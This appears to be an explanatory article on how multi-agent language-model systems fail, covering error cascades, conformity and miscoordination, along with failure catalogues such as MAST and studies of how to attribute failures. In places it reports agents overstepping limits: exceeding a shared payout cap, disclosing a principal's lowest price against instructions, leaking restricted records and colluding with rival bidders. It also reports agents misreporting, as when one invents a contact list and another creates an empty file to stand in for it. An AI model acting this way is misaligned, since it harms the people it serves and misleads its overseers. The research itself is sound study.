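# Error cascades, conformity and miscoordination in multi-agent language-model systems

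## How systems of several language-model agents work

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents that exchange text while working on the same task. Each agent runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. Developers use these groups to write software, search the web and prove theorems. Working in a group also creates new ways to fail. One agent's mistake can spread to the rest, an agent can drop a right answer because its peers gave another, and agents that share a job can interfere with each other's work. These failures all happen through the text the agents exchange, so explaining them starts with what an agent reads.

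### What an agent is and what it reads

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". According to *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), an agent has a prompt that sets its starting point, a record of the conversation so far, and some means of acting on its surroundings, such as tools.

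The example from here on is a small job for an online shop, which wants a discount code that takes $5 off an order. Someone has to find out how the shop's existing software stores prices, write a function that computes the reduced total, change the checkout page so that customers can enter the discount code, and write tests. The software stores prices in cents, so a $40 order appears as 4000.

An agent that gets this job starts with two pieces of text, its standing instructions and the request. The model reads both and writes a command, such as one to open the file that handles prices. A surrounding program, called the scaffolding or harness, carries out the command, adds the command and the file's contents to the text, and runs the model on all of it again to get the next command. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer instead. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science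 of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe the same cycle formally: each step adds one action and one result to the agent's history, and the system truncates the history when it exceeds the model's length limit.

An agent's *context* is the text that the model reads at a given step. It includes the instructions, the request, tool results, the agent's earlier output and any messages from other agents. The agent has no other information except what the model learned in training. Two agents running on the same model therefore differ only in their context and scaffolding, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out.

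An agent's context is limited to a certain number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Every file the agent opens and every dead end it explores stays in the context, which slows responses and raises the cost, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. The quality of the answers can also drop long before the context is full.

One agent's output enters another's context when a program copies it there. In sample code from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer writes that an order is not working. A lookup agent condenses the order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens long. The code then puts one line with the order's status and purchase date above the customer's question and gives both to a support agent. The support agent receives 50 to 100 tokens, without the full history. If the date in that line is wrong, nothing in the support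 agent's context contradicts it.

One agent can also pass text to another indirectly, by saving a file that the second agent later opens. The file's contents then enter the second agent's context like any other tool result.

### The same job in seven arrangements

A system's *topology* is the pattern of which agents receive output from which others. In a very simple topology, a single agent looks up the price format, writes the function, edits the page, then writes and runs the tests, all in one context. When it gets to the tests, the line that shows prices in cents is still in its context, but so is everything else it opened along the way.

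A developer who distrusts a single attempt can give the same request to three independent agents, each with its own copy of the shop's code and unable to see the others. A program then merges the results. It might keep the version that passes the most tests. If the answer is short, such as whether the shop stores dollars or cents, the program can hold a *vote*, which means taking the most common answer. A cruder method, used in the independent design that Kim and colleagues study, is to join the outputs together without comparing them.

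Most people first meet the arrangement with an *orchestrator*, an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and assembles their results. For the discount code, the orchestrator sends one worker to find the price format, receives the line "prices are in cents", and copies it into the instructions for two more workers, one writing the function and the other the page. The topology is a star with the orchestrator at the hub. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the orchestrator is itself an agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) explains that this main agent starts a subagent with a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes. The main agent may then send it more work.

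Workers in a star learn about each other's work only through the orchestrator. If the function worker renames its function, the page worker finds out only if the orchestrator notices that the change matters and passes it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck for this reason, and warns that details often get lost after several such relays.

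Agents that message each other directly avoid the detour. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of this kind in Claude Code, the company's coding product. The feature is off by default. A team lead starts several teammates, each with its own context, and puts tasks on a shared list. Teammates claim tasks from the list, and a file lock stops two of them from claiming the same task at once. A task can also depend on another, so no teammate could claim the tests for the discount function until the function was ready. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on disk. The page agent can write to the function agent's mailbox to ask what the function returns, and the question then appears in the function agent's context. If every agent can read messages from every other, the topology is a mesh.

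In a chain, the work moves in one direction. A planner writes a plan for the discount code, a programmer turns the plan into code, a tester tests the code and a reviewer approves it. In each *handoff*, one agent passes its product, or a summary of it, to the next agent, which continues from there. The tester sees the code but not the reasons behind it. Anthropic compares chains like this to a game of telephone, in which each handoff degrades the message, and advises developers to let the agent that builds a feature write its tests too. A chain can also send work back to an earlier agent. In a *generator-verifier loop*, one agent produces a version, and another checks it against stated criteria and returns it with any objections. The two continue until a version passes or they reach a set number of attempts.

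Some questions call for an argument more than for a division of labor, such as whether the shop should take off the $5 before or after it adds sales tax. In a *debate*, several agents each answer the question on their own, then read the others' answers and reasons and answer again, for one or more rounds. A vote can follow. Anthropic, for example, had groups of four agents discuss a choice such as whom to hire and then vote. Debating before the vote matters a good deal, because the vote then counts answers that have influenced one another instead of answers that the agents reached separately.

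The last arrangement is a shared forum, or more generally any store that all the agents can read and write. The agent that discovers the price format posts it, and the others find the post when they next look. No agent has to route the message, and if one agent stops, the rest can carry on. But no agent is responsible for combining the posts into a result, so two agents may follow the same lead or keep answering each other's posts without making progress. A message bus is similar, but agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers the posts that match.

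Working systems mix these designs. The largest example had one lead agent, 999 helpers and a common database where the agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work. Its task was a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes it as a toy experiment.

### Why people build them

The obvious advantage of using several agents is that they can work in parallel. Anthropic gives the example of a request to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent can split this into many small searches that run at the same time, whereas a single agent did the searches one by one and failed to find the answer. The gain is mostly in thoroughness. According to Anthropic, several agents often take longer than one would because they do much more computing in total.

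Keeping contexts separate is a less obvious reason to use several agents, and perhaps a better one. A worker looking for the price format may open thirty files, but the orchestrator receives only one line, which keeps its context free for the main job. Specialist roles help in a similar way. An agent with more than 40 tools for customer records, marketing and messaging tends to confuse similar operations, so developers split it into three agents with about a dozen tools each. They also separate roles that need conflicting instructions, such as a patient support agent and a strict code reviewer.

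Agents can also check each other's work. A verifier needs only the finished product and the criteria, so little information is lost in the handoff. Not knowing the background can even help. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes on a November event for developers, reports an observation by Clement Pang, who builds an open-source system for running many agents. Pang says that reviewers who never saw the discussion of a piece of code regularly spot an option that the original agent had not considered. This is a practitioner's impression, but it fits how contexts work, since the reviewer's context does not contain the arguments that led the first agent to its choice.

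By 2026 these systems were in ordinary commercial use. In Codex and Claude Code, a user can turn on subagents with one sentence. *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration* (Trent, 2026) cites a report by the data company Databricks, which found from the usage records of over 20,000 customers that multi-agent workflows grew by 327% in four months. The figure comes from a vendor, and a growth rate does not show how common the workflows were at the start.

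In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work on a shared codebase. Over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of agents had taken a little under two weeks to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check step by step. In November, the team of 1,000 that Martin describes reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher to steer it, although it started with a list of milestones and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

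Anthropic, which sells agent tools, reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. Lyu and colleagues found that on randomly drawn programming tasks, programs written with subagents passed only about one to five more tests per hundred, while a run cost up to 3.8 times as much as with a single agent. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explained when developers should merge subagents back into one main agent. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the advice, one unnamed customer compared the two approaches and measured roughly double the speed with a single agent.

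### Three things that can go wrong

Splitting the discount job among agents adds cost, but the failures it makes possible are a bigger concern. These can arise from the interaction alone, even when each agent does sensible work with the information in its context.

An *error cascade* is the spread of one agent's error to others that use it as a premise. Suppose the worker that looks up the price format relies on an outdated code comment and reports that the shop stores prices in dollars. The orchestrator copies this into its instructions. The function agent writes code that subtracts 5 from the price. The test agent, which has the same line in its context, writes a test that starts from a price of 40 and expects 35. The test passes and doesn't reveal the error, because the code and the test both rely on the same wrong format. The live shop stores prices in cents, so the price is 4000, the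 function returns 3995, and the customer saves five cents instead of five dollars.

*Conformity* means abandoning one's own independent answer for the one that peers have given. For example, three agents debate whether a shop's discount is applied before or after tax. One has found the shop's written policy and correctly answers "before". The other two answer "after" and give fluent reasons. In the second round, the first agent reads these reasons, writes that its peers make a good case, and changes its answer. The majority was already wrong, so the debate didn't change the outcome of the vote, but it removed a disagreement that might have prompted the developer to check the policy.

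*Miscoordination* occurs when agents' actions don't fit together, even if each action is reasonable alone. Here the function agent writes a function that returns the new total in cents: 3500 for an order of 4000. The page agent, working at the same time, writes code that treats the result as the amount of the discount and subtracts it from the price, so the customer pays $5 for a $40 order. Either reading of "apply the discount" would have worked if both agents had used it.

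The same problem occurs in real projects. When Anthropic first built its research system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. According to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, early attempts at the Fermat proof failed in a similar way. The agents lost track of the state of the project and repeated each other's work until they had a shared map of which statements depended on which.

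## How to tell whether interaction caused a failure

In the discount-code job, one worker trusted an outdated comment, and the customer saved five cents instead of five dollars. A single agent working alone could have made the same mistake, so the involvement of several agents does not show that their interaction caused the failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, limits its analysis to failures that arise between two or more agents and treats single-agent failures as background. This distinction is harder to apply to a real failure, but an investigator can read the record of the run to trace how the error developed, or repeat the job without the messages between agents and see whether the failure goes away.

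### Reading the record of a run

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit rules for reading records of agent runs. It is a toolkit for finding interaction failures in company workflows that agents carry out. It starts with a property that the workflow must preserve, such as a spending limit. The function φ(τ, K) equals 1 if the property still holds at the relevant point and 0 if it does not. τ is the record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and results, and K is the background for judging it, such as policies and permissions. If the evidence is insufficient to decide, the run remains unassessed.

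A broken property alone does not show that interaction was to blame, so Ma and colleagues require four things:

1. An identifiable boundary, which is a place where agents meet, such as a handoff, a review or a shared action.
2. A contribution by that boundary. It must introduce, amplify or authorize the violation, or preserve it in a way that matters.
3. A material effect, meaning that φ(τ, K) = 0.
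4. Evidence from specific steps in the record that connects the boundary to the effect.

In the main example, a customer contacts five service agents during one quarter. Each agent may pay out up to $20 without approval, but company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter. Five payments of $20 would come to $100 without any agent exceeding its own limit. The cap appears in a handbook that the agents can search, but no program enforces it. Checking earlier payments uses simulated time that the agents need to meet their deadlines. Another model plays the customer and is instructed to seek money from different agents without mentioning earlier payments.

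In 47 of 60 runs, several agents' payments together exceeded the cap, although each was within its own limit. The boundary here is the series of payments across roles, which contributed to the failure because no single payment exceeded $40. The material effect is the total in the payment ledger, and the evidence is the record of payment steps.

In one recorded run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already brought the total to $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15, bringing it to $65. Ma and colleagues still count this as an interaction failure, because the violation depends on payments from several roles, whatever the last two agents knew. That is debatable, because any payment beyond $40 broke the cap, so the billing agent also made a mistake of its own. Of the 48 runs that went over the cap in any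 way, 69% had the earlier total in the context of the agent that crossed it. An agent had searched the policy containing the limit in only about one in eight of these runs.

In one experiment, an employee's assistant passed a planning question to a specialist agent with access to confidential records. Specialists disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant gave it to the employee in 70 of them. In the other three, a boundary had clearly failed, but the information stopped at the assistant. Because the employee never saw it, the material effect that the definition requires is missing, and EAIR records an anomaly that a later step intercepted.

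In the other case, which is hypothetical, one agent makes up a figure and a second agent repeats it word for word in a summary, keeping the attribution and any hedges. Under EAIR's rules this is a single-agent failure plus transport, because the handoff added nothing to the error. The classification changes if a form records the figure as verified, if the summary drops the attribution or if an approval is based on the figure, provided that real harm to the protected property follows.

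Requiring step-level evidence can make an auditor's citations more accurate. Ma and colleagues had an AI auditor inspect 100 recorded runs. When it had to cite specific steps in a fixed format, the citations in 80 of its 81 findings matched the record, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote freely. A citation can match the record without proving the point, so someone still has to judge whether the cited steps support the diagnosis.

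All 60 compensation runs divided the five contacts among several agents, so the runs cannot show whether a single agent handling all five would have kept to the cap.

### Repeating the job without the interaction

A record shows the path an error took but not what would have happened if the agents had not interacted. To find that out, an experimenter needs a *matched control*, a run with the same model, task and computing budget but without peer messages.

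In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a control for debates. Five agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separately answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. When the five disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In the self-reflection condition, the prompt showed only the agent's own earlier answer and asked it to reconsider. The stance-only condition added the four peers' answers, and the full-reasoning condition also added their explanations. The prompts were otherwise identical and never mentioned a majority.

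Five agents answered each of 1,040 questions, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. After seeing their peers' answers, agents changed their own in 46.9% of pairs. Not all of these changes can be attributed to the peers, because agents also changed their answers in 37.0% of pairs under self-reflection, with no peer information. Hao and colleagues then looked only at the 3,277 pairs in which the agent had kept its answer under self-reflection. In 960 of these (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. In another 487, it switched only when it also saw their reasoning.

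Simply subtracting one rate from the other would have been misleading. The difference between 46.9% and 37.0% is about 10 points, but the 960 switches make up 18% of all pairs. These figures differ mainly because, in 581 pairs, the agent changed its answer when alone but kept it when it saw the peers' answers. Subtraction offsets these pairs against those in which peer answers led the agent to change, which hides much of the peers' influence.

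An agent that follows its peers has not necessarily made a mistake. Of the 960 switched answers, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The peers plausibly caused a failure only in the 295 that went from right to wrong.

Even these numbers depend on details of the control. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, three identical requests to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22% of comparisons, although the researchers had set the model's randomness to its minimum. Keeping an answer once is therefore weak evidence that an agent would always keep it, and some of the 960 switches may have been chance changes that happened to match a peer's answer. The control's wording also affects how often agents change their answers. When Hao and colleagues asked agents to "answer this question again", 8.8% of answers changed, compared with 16.7% when they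 asked agents to reconsider. If the control uses milder wording than the debate, researchers would wrongly attribute the effect of the wording to the peers.

The rate also varies greatly between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where agents running the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers under self-reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 48%, when it saw its peers' answers. The 37% is a result for one model and one prompt, so researchers can't subtract it from other studies' findings.

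### Baselines for divided facts and extra computing

Removing the messages is an unfair comparison when agents hold different information. If one agent knows the shop's price format and another knows its tax policy, neither can finish the job without messages. A more useful baseline is one agent that has all the facts. If it fails too, the task was probably too hard for the model. If it succeeds where the group fails, the problem is how the group divided or exchanged the facts. However, this agent needs a longer context, which can lower the quality of its answers.

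Ma and colleagues used a related baseline for contract reviews. A routing agent chose one of three reviewers based on how capable each claimed to be. Only the legal reviewer could open the company policies needed to spot the decisive flaw, a clause about where a supplier may store data. In 149 of 240 runs, the router chose someone else. In 90 further runs, each reviewer read the contract alone, without competing for the work. The loss from routing is the legal reviewer's solo score minus the chosen reviewer's score, or zero if the result is negative. Without the solo runs, a missed clause could equally mean that the model could not find it.

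Comparisons also need a baseline that uses a similar amount of computation. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a single answer used 700 tokens, while a debate with full reasoning used an average of 7,019 per question. If a debate beats a single answer, it may be because it used ten times as many tokens. A fair comparison is a vote among about ten independent answers, which would use about the same number of tokens as the debate. Hao and colleagues' plain vote had only five answers, but a vote after private reflection matched the debate's accuracy with 4,469 tokens.

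### Changing one feature of the interaction

An experimenter can keep the group and change how its members interact, instead of removing the interaction. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe using this design to study 15 kinds of failure. They vary features such as topology, the mix of agents, incentives or signs of authority, and aim to keep the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed.

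The clearest result comes from a chain of five agents that plans a medical treatment. The second agent recommends the plan that clinical guidelines support. The third plays a senior doctor with strong biases and recommends a worse plan. An auditor and a summarizer follow. In one condition, the instructions for these last two agents include a cue that emphasizes the doctor's experience, though they also note that authorities may be wrong. The other condition omits the cue. The chain chose the doctor's plan in all 10 runs with the cue and in none of the 10 without it. The biased doctor was present in both conditions, so his advice alone cannot explain the difference. These 20 runs isolate the effect of the cue well, but they cover only one scenario and don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

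A second experiment is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues gave ambiguous requests to GPT-4o alone, and it always asked for clarification. They then gave such requests to chains in which a planner or parser passed instructions to other agents. In all four scenarios, with three runs each, the chain went ahead without asking. One planner, for example, chose a Springfield without checking which one the user meant. They concluded that the multi-agent architecture suppresses clarification. However, the first agent in each chain had failed to ask before it received anything from another agent. Its instructions to act as a planner or parser may have been enough to cause the failure. A better control would give those same instructions to an agent working alone.

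Some of the other comparisons don't follow the stated design. In a pricing experiment, one group of sellers received a patient, long-term persona. In an experiment on shared computing power, the prompts differed in whether agents were instructed to put their own results or the system first. Differences between such groups may come from the instructions each agent received, even if the failure involves several agents.

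### Four kinds of failure

An *individual error* is one that an agent would make even if there were no other agents in the system. For example, a support agent with a $20 limit breaks its own rule if it pays out $30.

When another agent passes such an error on unchanged, it becomes a *carried error*, as when a summary repeats an invented figure word for word. The harm may occur far from the source, but the handoff did not make the claim more wrong or more convincing.

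An *amplified error* grows as it passes from agent to agent. Ma and colleagues tested a chain of agents with a meeting transcript in which a finance manager says he personally leans toward an 18% discount. The committee that has to approve discounts has not heard about it. Of the 146 first summaries that they could assess, 137 omitted the manager's hedge. The customer database offered only four status values, none of which could show that a manager favored the discount but nobody had asked the committee. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. In one of these runs, the first summary dropped the hedge, the database listed the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved.

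Finally, there can be *failure with no individual error*. In Huang and colleagues' computing experiment, five agents share a server with 20 units of capacity, and each may request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to more than 20, each agent receives

allocation = request × (20 / total requests)².

If all five agents request 8 units, the total is 40 and each receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2 units. If each had requested 4, each would have received 4. No single request breaks a rule, but together the requests leave every agent worse off. The label fits the first round best, because the agents received a report on the shortfall after each round. Every prompt also included an instruction to avoid overloading the server, so an agent that kept requesting 8 was arguably making a mistake. The checkout page from the discount job is a clearer example, since both agents interpreted "apply the discount"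 reasonably.

Amplified errors and failures in which no individual agent erred are *interaction-emergent*, meaning that the interaction causes or enlarges them. They should disappear or shrink in a matched run without the interaction. One run can contain several kinds of failure. In the $65 payout, no agent was tracking a shared limit, and two agents ignored a total they had just read.

### Can one agent's habits explain the group?

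A skeptic could argue that these failures come from individual models rather than from groups. A model that drops hedges, defers to senior colleagues or follows majorities has that disposition before it joins a team. Researchers could measure this disposition by giving a single agent scripted messages from imaginary peers, which takes much less compute than running a whole group.

Hao and colleagues did something close to this. They took 250 questions that a GPT-4o agent had answered wrongly and whose answers it had stuck with after self-reflection. They then showed the agent answers from four peers, choosing in advance how many were right. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of the peer answers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. These results show that the disposition can be measured, as the skeptic says.

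But it does not determine the outcome, since the agent's accuracy ranged from 5.6% to 89.2% depending on its peers. Suppose each of three agents switches its answer only when both peers disagree with it. If two start with the right answer, all three end up right, but if only one does, the same rule leaves all three wrong. In the server experiment, a request for 8 units is harmless if the other four agents ask for 3 each, and damaging if they also ask for 8.

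The skeptic has a good account of where these failures come from, but predicting when they occur requires knowing what a group's members will say to each other as well as how each one responds. In the actual groups that Hao and colleagues ran, about half of the agents that started wrong and held firm when alone had no peer with the right answer. For a single round of debate, the skeptic is nearly right, because someone who knew both the response rates and the mix of first answers could predict roughly how the vote would go. Over several rounds, each reply becomes part of the next agent's context, so anyone writing a script in advance would have to predict the conversation that the script was meant to replace.

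### Where the tests give different verdicts

Suppose one agent invents a figure and a reviewer passes it on unchanged. EAIR treats this as more than transport, because the review preserved an error it was supposed to stop, and counts it as an interaction failure if a material effect follows. Comparison with a matched run without the reviewer leads to the opposite conclusion, that the interaction made no difference, because the same figure reaches the same report in both runs.

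EAIR's rules identify the safeguard that needs repair, while the control shows whether adding an agent made the failure more likely. It seems best to call this case a neglected check, and to call it interaction-emergent only if the failure is rarer without the reviewer. That could happen if the first agent takes less care because it expects a review, but detecting this would require comparing runs with and without the reviewer.

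The verdicts can also differ when a later agent catches an error. In the discount experiment, the decision or submission status went wrong along the chain in 96 runs. In 60 of those, another agent stopped the error before it reached the customer. Someone comparing only the final emails would count those 60 runs as successes and miss how much the system depended on later agents catching errors.

The five-cent discount is a harder case. The orchestrator copied the line about dollars into its instructions word for word, which suggests transport, but the function agent and the test agent both relied on that line. The passing test then made the error look like a checked result, so the interaction probably counts as a contribution under EAIR's rules. A matched control might still show that the interaction didn't cause the failure, since a single agent that believed the outdated comment could have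 written the same function and the same useless test. To find out, the developer would have to run both the single agent and the multi-agent system many times with the comment in place and count how often each produces the wrong price.

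## What catalogues of failures have found

To learn which kinds of failure are common, researchers have collected records of many runs and sorted the failures into types. Tests of one failure at a time do not show this. The types mostly describe what is visible in the records, so knowing a failure's type is not always enough to identify its cause.

### How experts built the MAST catalogue

Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) with 150 records of runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The runs used five frameworks, which are software packages for running a group of agents, on programming and mathematics tasks. Six experts read the records without a prepared list of failures, noting what went wrong and grouping their notes until further records added no new types of failure. This took each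 expert over 20 hours.

Three annotators then checked whether different people would apply the types in the same way. In each of three rounds, they labeled five records separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the final rounds, it averaged 0.88. The annotators had spent about ten hours settling their differences by then, so newcomers who had only the written definitions might agree less. Kappa was 0.79 when people labeled runs from two frameworks that had not been used to build MAST.

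The full collection has 1,642 records from seven frameworks, too many for experts to read, so OpenAI's o1 model labeled them. On a test sample, its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and of all the failures it marked, 83% were also marked by the experts. The shares below therefore come mainly from the model's labels.

MAST has 14 failure types in three categories. The shares come from the latest version and add up to 100%, so they are proportions of all recorded failures, not of runs. The last column shows whether an agent working alone for a user could make the same mistake, which is the simplest form of the interaction test.

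| Type of failure | Share | Possible for one agent alone? |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** | |
| Ignoring the task's requirements | 11.8% | Yes |
| Overstepping or neglecting an assigned role | 1.5% | Yes |
| Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | Yes |
| Losing recent conversation history | 2.8% | Yes |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% | Yes |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | **32.4%** | |
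| Restarting a conversation without reason | 2.2% | Yes |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Yes |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| Withholding information from another agent | 0.85% | No |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% | Yes |
| **Task verification** | **23.5%** | |
| Ending too early | 6.2% | Yes |
| Checking little or nothing | 8.2% | Yes |
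| Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | Yes |

### What the shares can and cannot show

Only two of the 14 failure types require a second agent by definition, and together they account for less than 3% of recorded failures. In one case of withheld information, an agent in charge of a phone service had the required username format but did not send it to the supervisor agent. The supervisor did not request it, and logins failed repeatedly. A single agent would probably have read the service's documentation itself and had the format in its context.

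The category names can mislead. Reid and colleagues cite a finding, in their report for the Australian government, that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems was miscoordination between agents. This matches the 32% share of failures in MAST's middle category, but the largest type in that category is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, which can happen with only one agent. Without that type, the share drops to 19%.

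A failure that one agent could produce alone may still be more common in groups. A single agent can repeat a finished step, but an agent in a group may also repeat one because another agent did the work and never told it. Some of the MAST data suggest that how agents are arranged matters a great deal. Cemri and colleagues gave the same programming tasks and the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to two frameworks that simulate a software company. Agents failed to recognize when to stop in 94 of 100 runs with ChatDev, but in only 3 with MetaGPT. This may be because ChatDev's agents work in pairs that talk until one declares the task finished, whereas MetaGPT works more like an assembly line. The collection contains no matched single-agent runs, so we don't know how a single Qwen agent would have done on these tasks.

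Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. The frameworks faced different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not solve the problem, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organization. To test this, they changed ChatDev's design and kept its model, GPT-4o. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer had ended discussions before the chief executive agreed. New instructions gave the senior agent the final say, and the success rate rose from 25% to 34.4%.

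That is a rise from 8 successes to 11 on only 32 tasks. The new instructions also told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases, so the final say may not explain all of the improvement. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, the same change raised the score only from 89.6% to 90.3%. The experiment supports the claim that design matters, but it does not show that a group fails where a single agent would succeed.

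The shares also depend on which models and frameworks the runs used. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Agents using CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, drifted away from the task in 133 of 200 runs, while agents using Qwen2.5-Coder did so in 9 of 200. The shares have also changed between versions of the paper, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems fail in each way.

A recorded failure does not always explain why a run failed. In MetaGPT, o1 flagged ignored requirements in 33% of successful runs and 17% of failed ones. Each percentage appears to come from fewer than 20 runs, so the higher rate among successful runs could be chance. The result still shows that runs can succeed despite failures that MAST counts.

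### Agents that serve different people

All the agents in a MAST system work for the same user. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve different *principals*, the people or organizations they act for. For instance, a buyer's agent may negotiate with a seller's agent, or a law firm's agent may need documents that a client's agent holds. Each agent ran in an isolated environment with its own documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only through messages.

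The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. As with MAST, the researchers worked from the records toward the types, although they relied on automated tagging and checked the most important tags by hand. The resulting catalogue, A²-Failures, has 20 types in four categories:

- *Discovery and delegation* (five types): an agent does not find out what another agent knows or can do, or does not use what it receives.
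- *Grounding and record consistency* (five types): an agent has a wrong picture of what the others hold, or the agents file records that conflict.
- *Verification* (four types): an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and does nothing about it.
- *Conduct and fidelity* (six types): an agent acts against its principal's interests or breaks the rules, for example by colluding with rival bidders.

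In the clearest result, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test a peer's factual claim. Automated tagging can miss cases, so such checks may have been very rare rather than absent. Agents did sometimes repeat a peer's calculations, and they checked work when the procedure required it. In one software release, a mandatory comparison rejected the first version of a file, and the release went ahead only after later versions passed.

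Unchecked claims can make a group fail even when no agent is trying to deceive. In one scenario, agents had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, but only one of them could reach the web. After the system blocked its two attempts to use its built-in tool, it told the agent responsible for the answer that it could not search, and the group failed. In another run, a different agent with the same access sent its request through the command line and found the result.

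Agents also tended to contact another agent only if the task named the documents that agent held. One lead agent wrote an antitrust memo that listed an expert report as "not provided", although a specialist it had never contacted had the report. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1, because the scoring counted how many required points it covered, and a long memo can cover many of them without help from other agents. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the lead agent, the scores changed, whereas replacing the specialists raised about as many scores as it lowered. This suggests that the scores mostly measured the lead agent's work.

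Without a baseline run in which one agent has all the information and permissions, a low score does not show that the interaction between agents caused it. Shekkizhar and colleagues also ran each family of models in its own software, so their results cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the software. For this reason, they make claims about which failures occur, not how often.

They compared their 20 types with MAST and concluded that seven have no counterpart there. One of the seven is an agent's mistaken belief that it lacks an ability, as in the World Cup case. An agent working alone could make the same mistake, but it becomes a failure of interaction when other agents accept the report and stop trying.

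Other types change meaning when agents have different principals. MAST treats withholding information as a failure, but a negotiator is often supposed to withhold it. In one lease negotiation, the seller's agent confirmed the deal by sending the buyer's agent its complete record, including the lowest price its principal would have accepted, $350,000. Its instructions expressly prohibited this. The final agreement passed every check, so a catalogue based only on task success would have omitted the failure.

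### Sorting failures by how they spread

Reid and colleagues drew their categories from published research, not from runs of their own. They begin with systems that one organization controls and distinguish two kinds of interaction failure. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents act on different understandings of what they have told each other. *Propagation and contagion* occurs when something harmful spreads between agents, which may be an error, a wrong conclusion that the group comes to share, a gradual change in what agents treat as fact, or private data.

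Reid and colleagues add two categories for interactions between agents from different organizations, one for strategic behavior, such as deceptive bargaining, and one for failures of the shared infrastructure. For the open internet, where no authority governs all the agents, they also consider failures across whole populations of agents.

MAST has no type for an error that spreads or for a group that agrees on a wrong answer. An annotator could record either one as an incorrect check, but that label would not show how the failure came about. Reid and colleagues' categories describe these mechanisms better but have no counts. The existing counts cover symptoms, and no catalogue measures how often each cause operates.

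The categories can also overlap, as they did in a 2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organize an event, then asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real.

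Reid and colleagues use this incident to illustrate shared-understanding drift, which they define as having no initial error. But they acknowledge that an error cascade started it, and the first error was an invented list. A developer would need to fix both the invention, which the term "cascade" emphasizes, and the unmarked file that let the belief persist, which is the focus of "drift".

### Finding the agent and step responsible

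To repair a system, developers need to know where to make the change as well as what type of failure occurred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can find the source of a failure. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human annotators marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the error and 14.2% for naming the step where it occurred.

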